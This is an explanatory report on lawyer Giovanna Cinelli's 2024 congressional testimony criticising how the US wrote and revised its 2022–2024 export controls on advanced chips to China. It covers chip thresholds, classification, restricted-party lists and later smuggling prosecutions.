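# Giovanna Cinelli's assessment of US semiconductor and advanced computing export controls on China

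## Giovanna Cinelli and the US chip export rules

Giovanna Cinelli is an American lawyer who specialises in export controls, the laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. In May 2024 she testified about US controls on China before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body Congress created in 2000. Her case study was a series of rules on advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, and supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued these rules in October 2022, October 2023 and April 2024. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses.

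BIS wanted to keep China from using such chips, and the AI models that run on them, for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Cinelli did not dispute that aim, and she called the government's wish to move quickly understandable. She objected mostly to how the United States makes its controls. In her account, officials write them after a problem appears, revise them soon afterwards, and tell companies too little about how to comply.

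### Her career and the record of her views

By 2024 Cinelli had practised law for 37 years. *Giovanna M. Cinelli*, a short biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes her as a partner in the Washington office of the law firm Morgan Lewis, where she leads the international trade and national security practice. Her clients have included defence, aerospace, software, private equity and other high-technology companies. Morgan Lewis says she has handled dozens of export investigations and negotiated six consent agreements, a form of settlement, with the State Department. While practising law, she also served as an intelligence officer in the Naval Reserve, specialising in Soviet submarines.

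Since 1992 she has also served, with some breaks, on committees of people outside government who advise federal agencies. She joined the Regulations and Procedures Technical Advisory Committee, which advises the Commerce Department on export rules, in 1992 and was its vice chair from 1999 to 2001.

Cinelli knows the rules from the perspective of the companies that must follow them, and such companies pay her firm for advice. She told the Commission that she was speaking only for herself, as a fellow of George Mason University's National Security Institute, and not for any client. Her evidence is strongest on what happens inside an exporter's compliance office. Her written testimony offers no data on how the controls have affected China's chip industry or armed forces.

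That written statement, *Testimony of Giovanna M. Cinelli* (2024), is the main record of her views. Her oral statement and answers to commissioners are in the transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024). She shared the panel with Kevin Wolf, a lawyer at Akin who had helped run the export control system as an assistant secretary, and Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In her oral statement she named four problems: classifying products, identifying sanctioned parties, the limits of due diligence (the checks an exporter makes on a buyer before a sale), and purely reactive regulation.

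Little else is on record. In November 2022, a month after the first chip rule, she commented on the rules to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily. According to her firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Chip Industry Struggling With Complex BIS Rules, Seeking Clearer Guidance* (2022), she asked what BIS meant by "enhanced diligence" when a company already screened its customers, kept records and collected certifications. Her September 2021 testimony to the Commission is only background, because it came a year before the first chip rule. No signed article, interview or statement by her on the chip rules has turned up from 2025 or 2026, so her latest known assessment dates from May 2024.

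### How an export decision works

All three rules amended the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals. Cinelli described to the Commission the sequence of decisions a company has to make before any of these.

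An exporter begins by classifying the item. The Commerce Control List describes controlled items by their technical characteristics and gives each entry a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most important code for AI chips is 3A090, which BIS created in 2022. Finding the right entry requires understanding both the product and the regulations, and the State Department and the nuclear agencies keep separate lists that may also need checking. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry falls into a residual category, EAR99. Cinelli's examples include safety pins and a GPS-enabled tactical camera. The regulations contain no technical descriptions of EAR99 items, so a company may not learn how another firm's product is classified unless that firm or an agency discloses it.

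A mistake at this stage affects every later step. An exporter with the wrong code may apply to the wrong agency or conclude that it needs no licence. Cinelli compared such a mistake to the "fruit of the poisonous tree", the US criminal law doctrine that evidence from an illegal search taints any further evidence the police find through it.

The exporter next considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Each entry on the control list states the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and those reasons determine which destinations require a licence. The exporter then checks the other parties against government lists. BIS keeps three of these: the Entity List, the Unverified List and the Denied Persons List. An Entity List entry can require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, or only for some of them. The intended use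 can also create a licence requirement. A part that could go to most Chinese buyers without a licence may need one if the exporter knows it will end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

If these checks show that the sale needs a licence, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception, a standing permission that requires no application. The exporter must satisfy every condition of the exception and bears the risk of misreading one. If it does not use an exception, it must apply to BIS for an individual licence and wait while the Departments of State, Defense and Energy give their views. BIS can then approve the application, approve it with conditions, deny it, or return it without action, for example because the sale did not need a licence. The applicant is responsible for the application's accuracy, and a material omission is itself a violation.

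BIS reviews many applications under a presumption of approval or denial, but Cinelli stressed that neither guarantees a result. Officials can refuse an application that has a presumption of approval on national security or foreign policy grounds. They can also approve one that has a presumption of denial if they find conditions that reduce the risk, such as a shorter licence period or regular reports on how the buyer is using the item. A company on the Entity List can therefore sometimes receive controlled American goods lawfully.

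She mentions only those two presumptions in her written account, but the 2022 rule also provided for case-by-case review when chipmaking equipment was going to a plant in China whose owner had its headquarters in the United States or in certain partner countries. BIS would weigh the level of the technology, the plant's customers and its compliance plans. The omission doesn't weaken her argument, since case-by-case review gives an applicant even less indication of the likely outcome than a presumption does.

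### What the October 2022 rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022. It was an interim final rule, so it bound companies before the bureau had considered any public comments.

The rule created entry 3A090 for chips and entry 4A090 for computers and components that contain those chips. Exports of either to China now needed a licence, with a presumption of denial in most cases. Factories outside the United States make many of the most advanced chips, so a control on American shipments alone would have done little. BIS therefore added two "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made items produced with US technology, software or equipment. As a result, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence to be shipped to China. BIS also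 widened the range of foreign-made goods that need a licence when sent to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

BIS gave chipmaking tools their own entry, 3B090, and added a much broader control on end use. An exporter needed a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if it knew that the item would help develop or produce advanced chips at a plant in China. A similar control applied to supercomputers, which the rule defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.

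The last main element required "US persons", a category that includes American citizens and companies, to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even when the goods involved were outside the EAR. An American engineer who serviced a foreign-made machine in an advanced Chinese chip plant could break the rule without exporting anything.

BIS described the chip control as unilateral and promised to replace it if an international export control regime adopted its own. Most of the other measures were also unilateral, though Japan and the Netherlands later restricted exports of some of their own chipmaking equipment.

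### The October 2023 thresholds and the case of the A800

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published two rules on the same day, one on chips and supercomputers and the other on manufacturing equipment. In her testimony, Cinelli treats them as a single regulation and cites only the equipment rule in her footnote. She mentions the rearranged classification codes, clarifications about support by US persons, and some new licensing requirements. She omits the change that mattered most for AI chips, a new way of measuring them, which BIS set out in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

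The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary memory, at a total of 600 gigabytes a second or more. Its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on, also had to be 4,800 or more. BIS gave the example of 300 trillion floating-point operations a second at 16 bits, which comes to 4,800.

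Nvidia's A800, a chip that the company sold in China after the first rule, shows what followed from joining the two. The example is not Cinelli's. The usual figure for the A800's speed is about 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so the computation test gives

312 × 16 = 4,992,

which is above 4,800. But Nvidia had set the chip's link to other chips below 600 gigabytes a second. Since the rule required both, the A800 fell outside 3A090, and Nvidia could sell it in China without the licence that the entry would otherwise have required. Link speed matters when a developer trains a large model across thousands of chips at once, so the slower link was a real handicap. Each chip could still calculate at a rate above the threshold.

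In 2023 BIS dropped the communication test. It renamed the computation measure "total processing performance" and made a score of 4,800 enough by itself to bring a chip meant for data centres under the control. The A800 was now controlled because its unchanged score of 4,992 was 4 per cent above that threshold.

The margin was so small that slowing the chip slightly would bring its score under the limit. At 290 trillion operations a second, the score would be 4,640. BIS had prepared for this with a second measure, performance density, which relates a chip's processing performance to its area. A data-centre chip that scored 1,600 or more fell under the strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, if its density was at least 5.92. A less strict part, 3A090.b, covered chips with scores from 2,400 up to 4,800 and densities from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips that scored 1,600 or more with densities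 from 3.2 up to 5.92. One part or the other would have covered the slower A800 unless its density was below 1.6. BIS said it needed the wider scope to reach chips that had stayed under the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

For a chip under 3A090.b, an exporter could use a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, by telling BIS about the planned sale to China. BIS then had 25 days to review the notice and object. The exception also covered powerful chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres. A data-centre chip under 3A090.a, such as the A800, did not qualify, so a sale to China needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial.

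The new rule also extended the 2022 chip licence requirement from China to a much longer list of countries that the EAR group together for security reasons, leaving out close partners. For most of the added countries, BIS would presume approval, because it was concerned that chips might pass through them to other places. It would presume denial for Macau and for countries in a narrower group, D:5, which includes China. A firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country also needed a licence for these chips wherever it received them. For example, the German subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company could no longer buy them on the same terms as other German customers.

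### The April 2024 corrections and the rules since

BIS issued the third rule on 29 March 2024, and it took effect on 4 April, according to *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), a post by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The rule was meant to correct "inadvertent errors" in the two October 2023 rules and clarify them, according to its own summary, which is reproduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) by the compliance-software company Visual Compliance. Cinelli described it as more consequential. She said BIS reimposed restrictions on items that the earlier rules had excluded or omitted, added to the diligence that exporters must do, and updated technical parameters and licensing policies. She testified seven weeks after the rule took effect, and this third round of changes in eighteen months supported her complaint that the rules keep changing.

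The rules have changed considerably since then. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that permits sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a far more powerful chip than the A800, and the government coupled it with a 25 per cent import tariff that works in practice as an export fee, as the think tank CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains. In November 2026 BIS tightened other controls with another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other D:5 countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

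## The cost of complying with rules that keep changing

Cinelli's main argument is that BIS wrote the chip controls quickly, in reaction to a problem that had already appeared, and so left them vague and incomplete. BIS then had to rewrite them twice in eighteen months. Cinelli argues that each rewrite imposed new costs on the companies, universities and suppliers that had adapted to the previous version, and that the costs were highest when BIS reversed itself. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

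### Reaction and haste

Cinelli says that US export laws in general deal with a critical issue only after someone has identified it, and that a system that only reacts "is destined to be behind". For the chip rules, she cites BIS's 2022 explanation that it was responding to "immediate concerns" about what China had already shown it could and would do with advanced chips. She told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that this reactive approach dates from the 1990s, when the United States stopped trying to deny and delay its rivals' access to technology and tried to "run faster" instead, without making the investments this required.

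The same diagnosis was made by people who wanted much tougher controls than exporters did. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), then chaired by the Republican Michael McCaul, complained in a report on BIS that the bureau generally acted only after a crisis. The committee said BIS had controlled advanced chips and supercomputers only after the discovery that US technology had helped China develop hypersonic weapons, and had put the Chinese supercomputing firm Phytium on the Entity List only after the *Washington Post* exposed the firm's role in weapons programmes.

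The 2022 rule was more "reactive" in its timing than in its content. Kevin Wolf, the former assistant secretary who testified beside Cinelli, explains to foreign audiences that the United States controls the tools that make the chips, the chips that go into the computers, and the computers that help design a better missile. Because the controls start with chipmaking tools, they also affect weapons that nobody has designed yet.

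Cinelli bases her claim that haste left the rule vague on the public comments BIS received about it. She says commenters complained of vagueness, unclear requirements, ineffective controls and practical problems in implementing the rule. She quotes no commenter and gives no count, and her footnote uses BIS's reference number for its October 2023 equipment rule. The bureau's later corrections are better evidence for her claim.

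Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the government had to act swiftly and alone. In response, Cinelli called swift action "understandable", but she objects to the burden it puts on everyone who has to follow the rules, especially when officials "recontrol" items they had earlier released.

### What BIS took back in April 2024

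The third rule contains a clear case of recontrolling. In October 2023, BIS had added sub-entries ending in "z" to several existing codes to mark products containing one of the newly controlled chips or computers. One of these codes, 4A003, covers certain computers, which needed a licence on national security grounds for every destination except Canada. But for a 4A003 computer containing a 3A090 chip, the October text removed the national security ground and left only regional stability, which applied to far fewer countries.

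Contrary to what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted, a computer containing one of the most sensitive chips no longer needed a licence for many destinations, including close US partners, while a 4A003 computer without such a chip still did. BIS acknowledged that the change would "in essence implement a decontrol" and restored the earlier grounds in twelve entries. A company that had correctly adjusted its procedures to the October text had to change them back just over five months after BIS published it.

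BIS also added masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the patterned plates used to print the finest circuits, to the list of items that US persons may not support in China without a licence. It said it had "unintentionally excluded" them. In ten entries, it deleted references to a nonexistent note, explaining that the references had no substantive effect but might confuse exporters.

Cinelli's summary leaves out the parts of the April rule that helped exporters. For less sensitive chips, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review under two of its controls. It made the same change for chipmaking equipment when a tool outside the licence requirement could do the job. It also explained that one notice under the Notified Advanced Computing exception could cover several shipments to the same buyer.

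Haste explains the April 2024 corrections much better than it explains the main change to the chip thresholds in October 2023. BIS dropped the communication test after Nvidia had built the A800 to fall just below it. More careful drafting might have anticipated that move, but companies can design around any numerical limit, and the gap stays open unless the regulator revises the limit. In April, BIS was mostly correcting its own text. An outside reader given a draft could have spotted a reference to a missing note, and perhaps the accidental release of the computers.

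Cinelli attributes the cost of compliance to frequent rule changes, but doesn't estimate it in money or staff time. Control lists change as technology advances, so a company has to keep checking its products against the current text and adjusting its compliance programme to close any gaps. With three rules in eighteen months, companies had to do this repeatedly for the same products. She adds that the pace also strains the government, because its enforcement staff have to keep up with the changes.

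### Classification and the 15 definitions of AI

Frequent changes to the codes matter so much to Cinelli because she regards classification as the foundation of the whole system. She called classification "the bane of every company's existence". The code determines whether an exporter needs a licence, and it can also affect government contracts and official reviews of foreign investment. According to Cinelli, the two mistakes cited most often in BIS's civil enforcement cases are misclassifying an item and failing to identify a sanctioned party.

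Cinelli finds the residual category, EAR99, particularly troublesome. She cites the number of civil cases over the previous 15 years in which companies had sent EAR99 items to sanctioned parties. These cases support her point only loosely, because a company may have misunderstood the item or failed to recognise the buyer, and she does not separate the two.

Cinelli also told the Commission that the US government has at least 15 different definitions of artificial intelligence, spread across the White House science office, several defence authorisation acts and the Commerce Department's control list. Without common definitions, she said, export controls begin on "a foundation of sand".

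This complaint is weaker against the chip rules than against other technology controls. An exporter can classify a chip under 3A090 without defining AI. It needs two numbers, the chip's processing performance and performance density, and it needs to know whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Only the last of these leaves much room for argument. In April 2024 BIS addressed part of that uncertainty by telling exporters who use the notification exception to send a data sheet or other document showing what the chip was designed for and how the maker markets it.

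The point applies more strongly to the restrictions on American investment in China that the Treasury was then preparing. They were to cover chips, quantum technology and AI, but Cinelli told the Commission that only chips had classifications mature enough to guide investors. She wanted officials to define quantum technology and AI by performance or by thresholds. She illustrated the difficulty with drug research, where AI that improves clinical trials could also help someone design a virus.

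### The case for acting first

In 2022, BIS could have taken a slower route under Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which requires the government to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. BIS must invite public comment before controlling a technology under that section. The law firm Wiley noted in its client alert *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that BIS avoided this route by citing an urgent need to counter China's activities, and took comments after the rule took effect.

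The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that China was already using the technology for purposes the rule was meant to prevent, including producing weapons of mass destruction. If that was right, each month of consultation would have harmed security. Chinese buyers would also have learned from a comment period which products to stockpile, though BIS did not give this reason in the passage Wolf quotes from the rule.

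Stockpiling is a good reason not to publish a draft rule, but a weaker reason to keep it from everyone outside government. BIS has advisory committees of industry specialists, including the one on which Cinelli served, and could in principle consult some of their members in confidence. This would address her complaint about drafting errors without giving buyers months of warning, though her testimony does not propose it.

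Wolf disputed that policy had been unstable. In his written evidence to the Commission, he said US aims had been "relatively coherent and stable" since late 2022. The government wanted to stop or delay China's development and production of advanced chips, the equipment that makes them, the processors that run AI, and supercomputers. In his view, every later correction served those same aims. He also thought the rules had to be complex to deal with complicated supply chains without restricting more trade than necessary.

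Wolf and Cinelli can both be right, since he was describing the policy and she was describing the text of the rules. A compliance officer deciding whether a computer needs a licence for export to Germany works from the text, and for 4A003 the answer changed twice while the policy stayed the same. Wolf came close to Cinelli's position on complexity when he called the latest rules among the most complex export controls ever published. He warned that this complexity could make them less effective and said that BIS's budget for training and outreach had not grown to match.

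McCaul's House Foreign Affairs Committee drew a different lesson from the record of reactive controls. It wanted BIS to restrict technology pre-emptively, even if it looked harmless at the time, and to presume that every Chinese entity would divert what it bought to military or surveillance uses. It also wanted licensing officials to be "more willing to deny licenses" and to stop seeing themselves as the voice of business. Cinelli also asks for anticipatory rules, but she wants them to be "targeted", and most of her proposals concern clarity. Earlier controls would not necessarily cost less to follow, because officials who restrict a technology before they know which uses are dangerous may have to draw the first version broadly and revise it as they learn.

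### One list, but not one agency

Her best-known remedy is a single control list that would combine the Commerce Control List with the State Department's munitions list, the nuclear regulations and other export lists. Every agency would use the same definitions but keep its separate role in licensing decisions. The Commerce and State Departments may have different reasons for licensing a drone, she told the Commission, but "it's still drones". She saw no practical obstacle, though she acknowledged that congressional committees are keen to keep their jurisdictions.

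Wolf told the Commission that he had spent seven years as assistant secretary working on a single list, which was central to the Obama administration's export control reform. He still thought it was a good idea, and said the reformers had got most of the way but had not finished. Their experience is a reason to doubt that the obstacles are small.

A single list would help a company that doesn't know which agency controls its product. It would have done little about the chip rules, where the confusion arose within one agency's list. BIS accidentally released the 4A003 computers because of how it had divided its own entries, and merging those entries with the munitions list would not have prevented the mistake.

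Commissioner Randall Schriver asked why, given all the talk of single lists, there should not also be a single agency. Cinelli objected, drawing on her years in naval intelligence, where she had seen groupthink affect decisions. She feared that a merger would dilute the different aims that separate departments bring to a licence application. Wolf disagreed. The reform he had worked on included a single agency, with one enforcement structure and one computer system, but State, Defense and Energy would still have contributed their expertise. He thought such a system would be easier for exporters to understand and for prosecutors to enforce.

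The existing process gives some idea of how much the separate departments matter. When they disagree about an application, it can go to an Operating Committee chaired by a BIS official, and from there to more senior committees. By Wolf's figures, BIS processed 41,446 applications in the 2021 fiscal year, of which 568 (about 1.4 per cent) went to the Operating Committee and 80 went one level higher. These figures don't count the cases in which one department changed another's mind before that stage, which is part of what Cinelli wanted to protect.

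Involving several departments also does little if one can overrule the rest. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Operating Committee made 112 decisions without consensus in fiscal year 2017, and 18 of them went against the majority of the departments. The chair can overrule the majority because the other members only advise, although a department that objects has five days to appeal. If Cinelli's worry is that differing views will lose influence, voting rules and appeal deadlines matter as much as the number of agencies.

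### Reviving the critical technologies lists

Only one of Cinelli's proposals deals directly with the problem of reacting too late. She suggested reviving the Defense Department's lists of militarily critical, developing and disruptive technologies. She told the Commission that the department published binders of these lists in the 1970s and 1980s. For a field such as hypersonics, a chart would list perhaps nine countries, with coloured dots filled in fully or partly to show each one's capability. Officials compared these charts with the licences they had issued to judge whether another export would add to a country's capabilities. She recalled that in the 1990s the director of the Pentagon's technology security office told Congress he would love to continue the work but had no budget for it.

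Her suggestion came in reply to Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who had proposed organising controls around capabilities. Wolf answered that the Commerce Control List already covers the inputs for AI, quantum technology and advanced chips, and that the White House science office publishes a more abstract list of critical technologies to study. The old charts recorded how far each foreign country had progressed, but neither list does so, as he described them. That information would help officials anticipate problems and judge whether a control could still make a difference.

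However, Congress has already told the government to look ahead. Since 2018, Section 1758 has required it to keep searching for emerging and foundational technologies, and McCaul's committee complained that the search had produced no controls on foundational ones. A revived Pentagon list could inform that search, but the list would need money and specialist staff, and BIS would still have to act on the findings.

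### Congress, the courts and *Loper Bright*

Cinelli also wanted Congress to give BIS clearer instructions, modelled on the legislation that eased defence trade among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States under their AUKUS security partnership. She asked for faster licensing and for officials to explain their decisions. She argued that an applicant told only that it was refused on grounds of "national security" or "foreign policy" learns nothing that would help it avoid the same mistake. Wolf agreed that licensing standards should be public, but he wanted individual applications kept confidential so that companies would be candid with the government. He also pointed out that the regulations do not define a presumption of approval or denial, which Congress or BIS could fix without disclosing any company's business.

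She thought a pending Supreme Court case might make such legislation urgent. Under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. On 28 June 2024, five weeks after the hearing, the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still consider the agency's view, and where Congress has given an agency discretion, they must respect that discretion within its limits.

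Cinelli had warned that BIS "could find itself constrained" by such a ruling. The ruling's effect on export controls is limited, because Congress exempted most of what BIS does under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. ECRA also gives the bureau very wide discretion, which Wolf called an "extraordinary grant" of authority. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or goes beyond what ECRA permits.

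The bureau's rulemaking since then shows no obvious sign of constraint. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued another interim final rule, which took effect on publication and allowed 60 days for comments afterwards. The same document formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. BIS had announced the rescission in May 2025 and never enforced the rule, but its text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Exporters meanwhile had to know which parts of the published regulations the government meant to apply. This supports Cinelli's complaint about unstable rules better than the court case does.

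### Learning the rules from penalties

When Commissioner Kimberly Glas asked the witnesses to grade the controls and their enforcement, Cinelli declined to give a letter grade. She said BIS already had enough legal power to punish violations and should think harder about which cases it brings. Companies study those cases to see how officials interpret the regulations and to decide where to put their compliance staff, so a poorly chosen case can mislead a whole industry.

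Peter Harrell, the third witness on the panel, cited financial sanctions as a precedent. Before the attacks of September 2001, he said, the Treasury brought many sanctions cases with fairly small fines. Afterwards it brought fewer cases with much larger fines, to push banks to invest seriously in compliance. Large penalties can get a company's attention, but the company learns how to comply only if officials also explain what it should have done.

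Official statements can add to the confusion. Cinelli noted that neither ECRA nor the EAR requires an exporter to have a compliance programme, and that BIS had long let companies decide how to manage their risks. Yet in April 2023 Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, wrote in a policy memo that industry and universities "must have" proper compliance systems. He also warned that BIS could treat a decision not to disclose a known violation as an aggravating factor.

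Since then, enforcement has become harsher while official help has declined. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published in September 2026, reports that penalties are rising, that government training and outreach have slowed, and that pending legislation could raise fines further. In November, Powers (2026) also wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Companies therefore have to learn more of the rules from the penalties imposed on other companies that have already broken them.

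## Circumvention and the problem of knowing the buyer

A company can read the chip rules correctly and still break them by selling to the wrong buyer. Cinelli treated this mainly as a problem for honest companies that lack information. She did not estimate how many chips smugglers were moving into China, and her remedies would do more to help careful exporters than to hinder determined smugglers.

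### The argument over "gaming"

Michael Wessel, who co-chaired the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing, asked the witnesses what kinds of "gaming" needed attention. He gave the example of the codes US agencies use to classify businesses by industry. Companies usually choose their own code, and Wessel thought some chose codes to avoid government scrutiny.

Cinelli distinguished gaming from "taking advantage of the flexibility of the system". A firm that offers both legal and consulting services may fit two or three codes, and there is no guidance on which to pick. She would keep the flexibility but have officials say which factors should decide the choice, and she thought they should do the same for export classification. Without clearer criteria, she expected "foot faults", or technical violations. Wessel stood by the word "gaming" and asked whether there was a way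 to prohibit it. Cinelli returned to the need for definitions.

"Circumvention" can cover different kinds of conduct. A company may lawfully use a rule's limits, as Nvidia did when it designed the A800 to fall just below a threshold. It may make an honest mistake, such as failing to discover that a sanctioned firm owns its customer. Or it may evade the rules deliberately, with false paperwork or a front company. BIS can fine a company for an honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully.

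Clearer criteria would reduce honest mistakes, but they would not have kept the A800 out of China. If anything, they would make lawful avoidance easier, because a company would know exactly what the rules allow.

### Why checks on a buyer fail

Exporters need records from a customer's country to know who they are selling to. Cinelli told the Commission that data from China had become very difficult to get and in some cases had stopped coming, which made it "almost impossible" to decide whether a Chinese party was legitimate.

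Robin Cleveland, the Commission's chair, asked whether China was restricting data to get around sanctions and export controls. Cinelli worried instead that China might have decided it already had enough data to develop AI on its own, out of American sight. Peter Harrell thought Beijing had several motives, including fear of espionage, but he believed its crackdown on firms that investigate other companies was mainly meant to stop Western businesses from complying with sanctions and similar laws. Kevin Wolf took no position on the motive. He said helping companies comply had become steadily harder over the past year, and one of his nine recommendations was to study the problem.

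The motive matters for policy, though it makes little difference to an exporter who cannot get the records. If Harrell is right, Beijing has a reason to close any new sources Western companies find, and stricter diligence requirements will produce less and less information.

Even a complete record can mislead an American reader because, Cinelli said, Chinese rules on forming companies and on what counts as a private or a government organisation differ from American ones. An exporter may see a company organised under Chinese law, conclude that it is private, and miss its ties to the state. She noted that some people doubt whether a truly private Chinese company can exist.

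A buyer can also be off limits without appearing on any list. Cinelli's example was the "50 percent rule" of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the Treasury office that administers financial sanctions. Under this rule, a company counts as sanctioned if parties on the Treasury's main sanctions list together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly.

Suppose an American firm receives an order from a company that no government list names. Sanctioned company A owns 30 per cent of the buyer. A holding company, H, owns another 25 per cent, and people with no sanctions against them own the rest. H is not on a list either, but sanctioned company B owns 60 per cent of it. Since B owns more than half of H, H counts as sanctioned, and its whole stake in the buyer goes into the total:

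30 + 25 = 55 per cent.

The American firm needs the Treasury's permission to make the sale. If B owned only 49 per cent of H, H's stake would not count, the total would be 30 per cent, and the 50 percent rule would not block the sale. The outcome therefore depends on who owns H, which is not a party to the transaction. Searching the names of the buyer and its direct shareholders would reveal only A's 30 per cent.

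In May 2024 BIS had no equivalent rule for its Entity List, so restrictions on a listed company did not automatically extend to subsidiaries that BIS had not named. Since October 2023, however, exporters of advanced chips had needed to know where a buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered.

The US government sometimes has the information that exporters lack but does not publish it. In her written testimony, Cinelli accepts that officials may have good reasons for this, such as protecting intelligence gathering. But an exporter can then break the law by dealing with a party that officials have already identified, and she describes some of this risk as "irremediable before an error occurs".

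Cinelli supports her point with the agencies' own statements. In December 2020, when BIS named a group of foreign "military end users", it said that publishing the names would inform all exporters at the same time. In May 2024, the Energy Department declined to list the foreign officials whose involvement could affect a company in the battery supply chain. The department said the list would change often and leave people out, and that it lacked the resources to do the work for every company. Cinelli argues that exporters face the same limits.

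### Nineteen lists and the case of Huawei

Cinelli wanted Congress to authorise a single list of restricted parties, and the government to tell industry more about those parties' subsidiaries and affiliates, the companies they half own, and organisations about which little is public. A better search tool would not satisfy her, because commercial software and a federal website already bring the lists together, but agencies put parties on them for different purposes.

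Commissioner Jonathan Stivers said he had tried to work out where Chinese companies stood across the American lists and had "failed miserably". Cinelli had put 19 lists on one chart and found that the same company often appeared on ten or eleven of them, and that the exceptions were usually subsidiaries or affiliates that had raised a particular concern. She asked why businesses needed ten lists to show the same name and address.

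Stivers also asked whether China should have its own list. Cinelli said she had no "defined view" but doubted it would be effective. She said the government might want a list for another country in ten years, and then another.

Harrell had noticed the same overlap and favoured an easier central search. But he argued that separate lists partly reflect deliberate choices about how hard to press each company. The United States had restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and American investment in it, without placing it on the Treasury's main sanctions list. Listing it there could have made it hard for operators such as Deutsche Telekom to keep using Huawei equipment already in their networks.

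Cinelli came close to Harrell's view when Commissioner Jacob Helberg proposed a true blacklist. She said its value would depend on the objective, because full sanctions cut a company off from banking and shipping as well as American goods. They could also stop an American company from buying a foreign product to take it apart and learn from it.

A single list could accommodate both of them if it had one entry for each company and stated which restrictions applied. That would save exporters time, but a company that appears on ten lists is already easy to find. Exporters most need help identifying subsidiaries that appear on only one list and buyers, like the one in the example above, that appear on none, and a single list would help least with these.

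### Explaining licence decisions

Commissioner Leland Miller asked why the government did not publish its licensing decisions on Entity List companies. Wolf wanted individual applications kept confidential, with access limited to officials and congressional oversight committees. He added that Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC were unusual because BIS had policies of granting some licences for them. About 99 per cent of the roughly 2,000 listed parties faced a presumption of denial.

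Cinelli pointed out that the Treasury had released hundreds of pages of sanctions licences, including the names of the parties, after a freedom-of-information request from the *New York Times*. The Treasury had not seemed to share Wolf's concern. She also wanted officials to say which specific acts would lead them to refuse a licence or put a company on a list. BIS had published a general standard for the Entity List and a memo on what happens when a foreign government blocks checks on how a buyer is using American goods, but she did not think either gave companies enough guidance.

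BIS could meet part of her request by giving its reasons only to the applicant. Published criteria would help many more companies, but they would also show evaders which behaviour attracts attention.

### The smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors have since described several schemes that look very different from a foot fault. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Department of Justice announced the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors say he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers to China.

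Others allegedly bought, or tried to buy, inside the United States. In a case from March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an attempt to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. In November 2025, the department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people living in the United States in a conspiracy to export Nvidia chips.

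Cinelli's proposal for sharing information could help a supplier like the California company if officials already had doubts about the buyers. It would help much less when a supplier's own staff are involved in evading the controls. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over the sale of 130 advanced Nvidia servers to Chinese customers. The accused included employees of the server maker Super Micro and a senior Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors called the "central figure".

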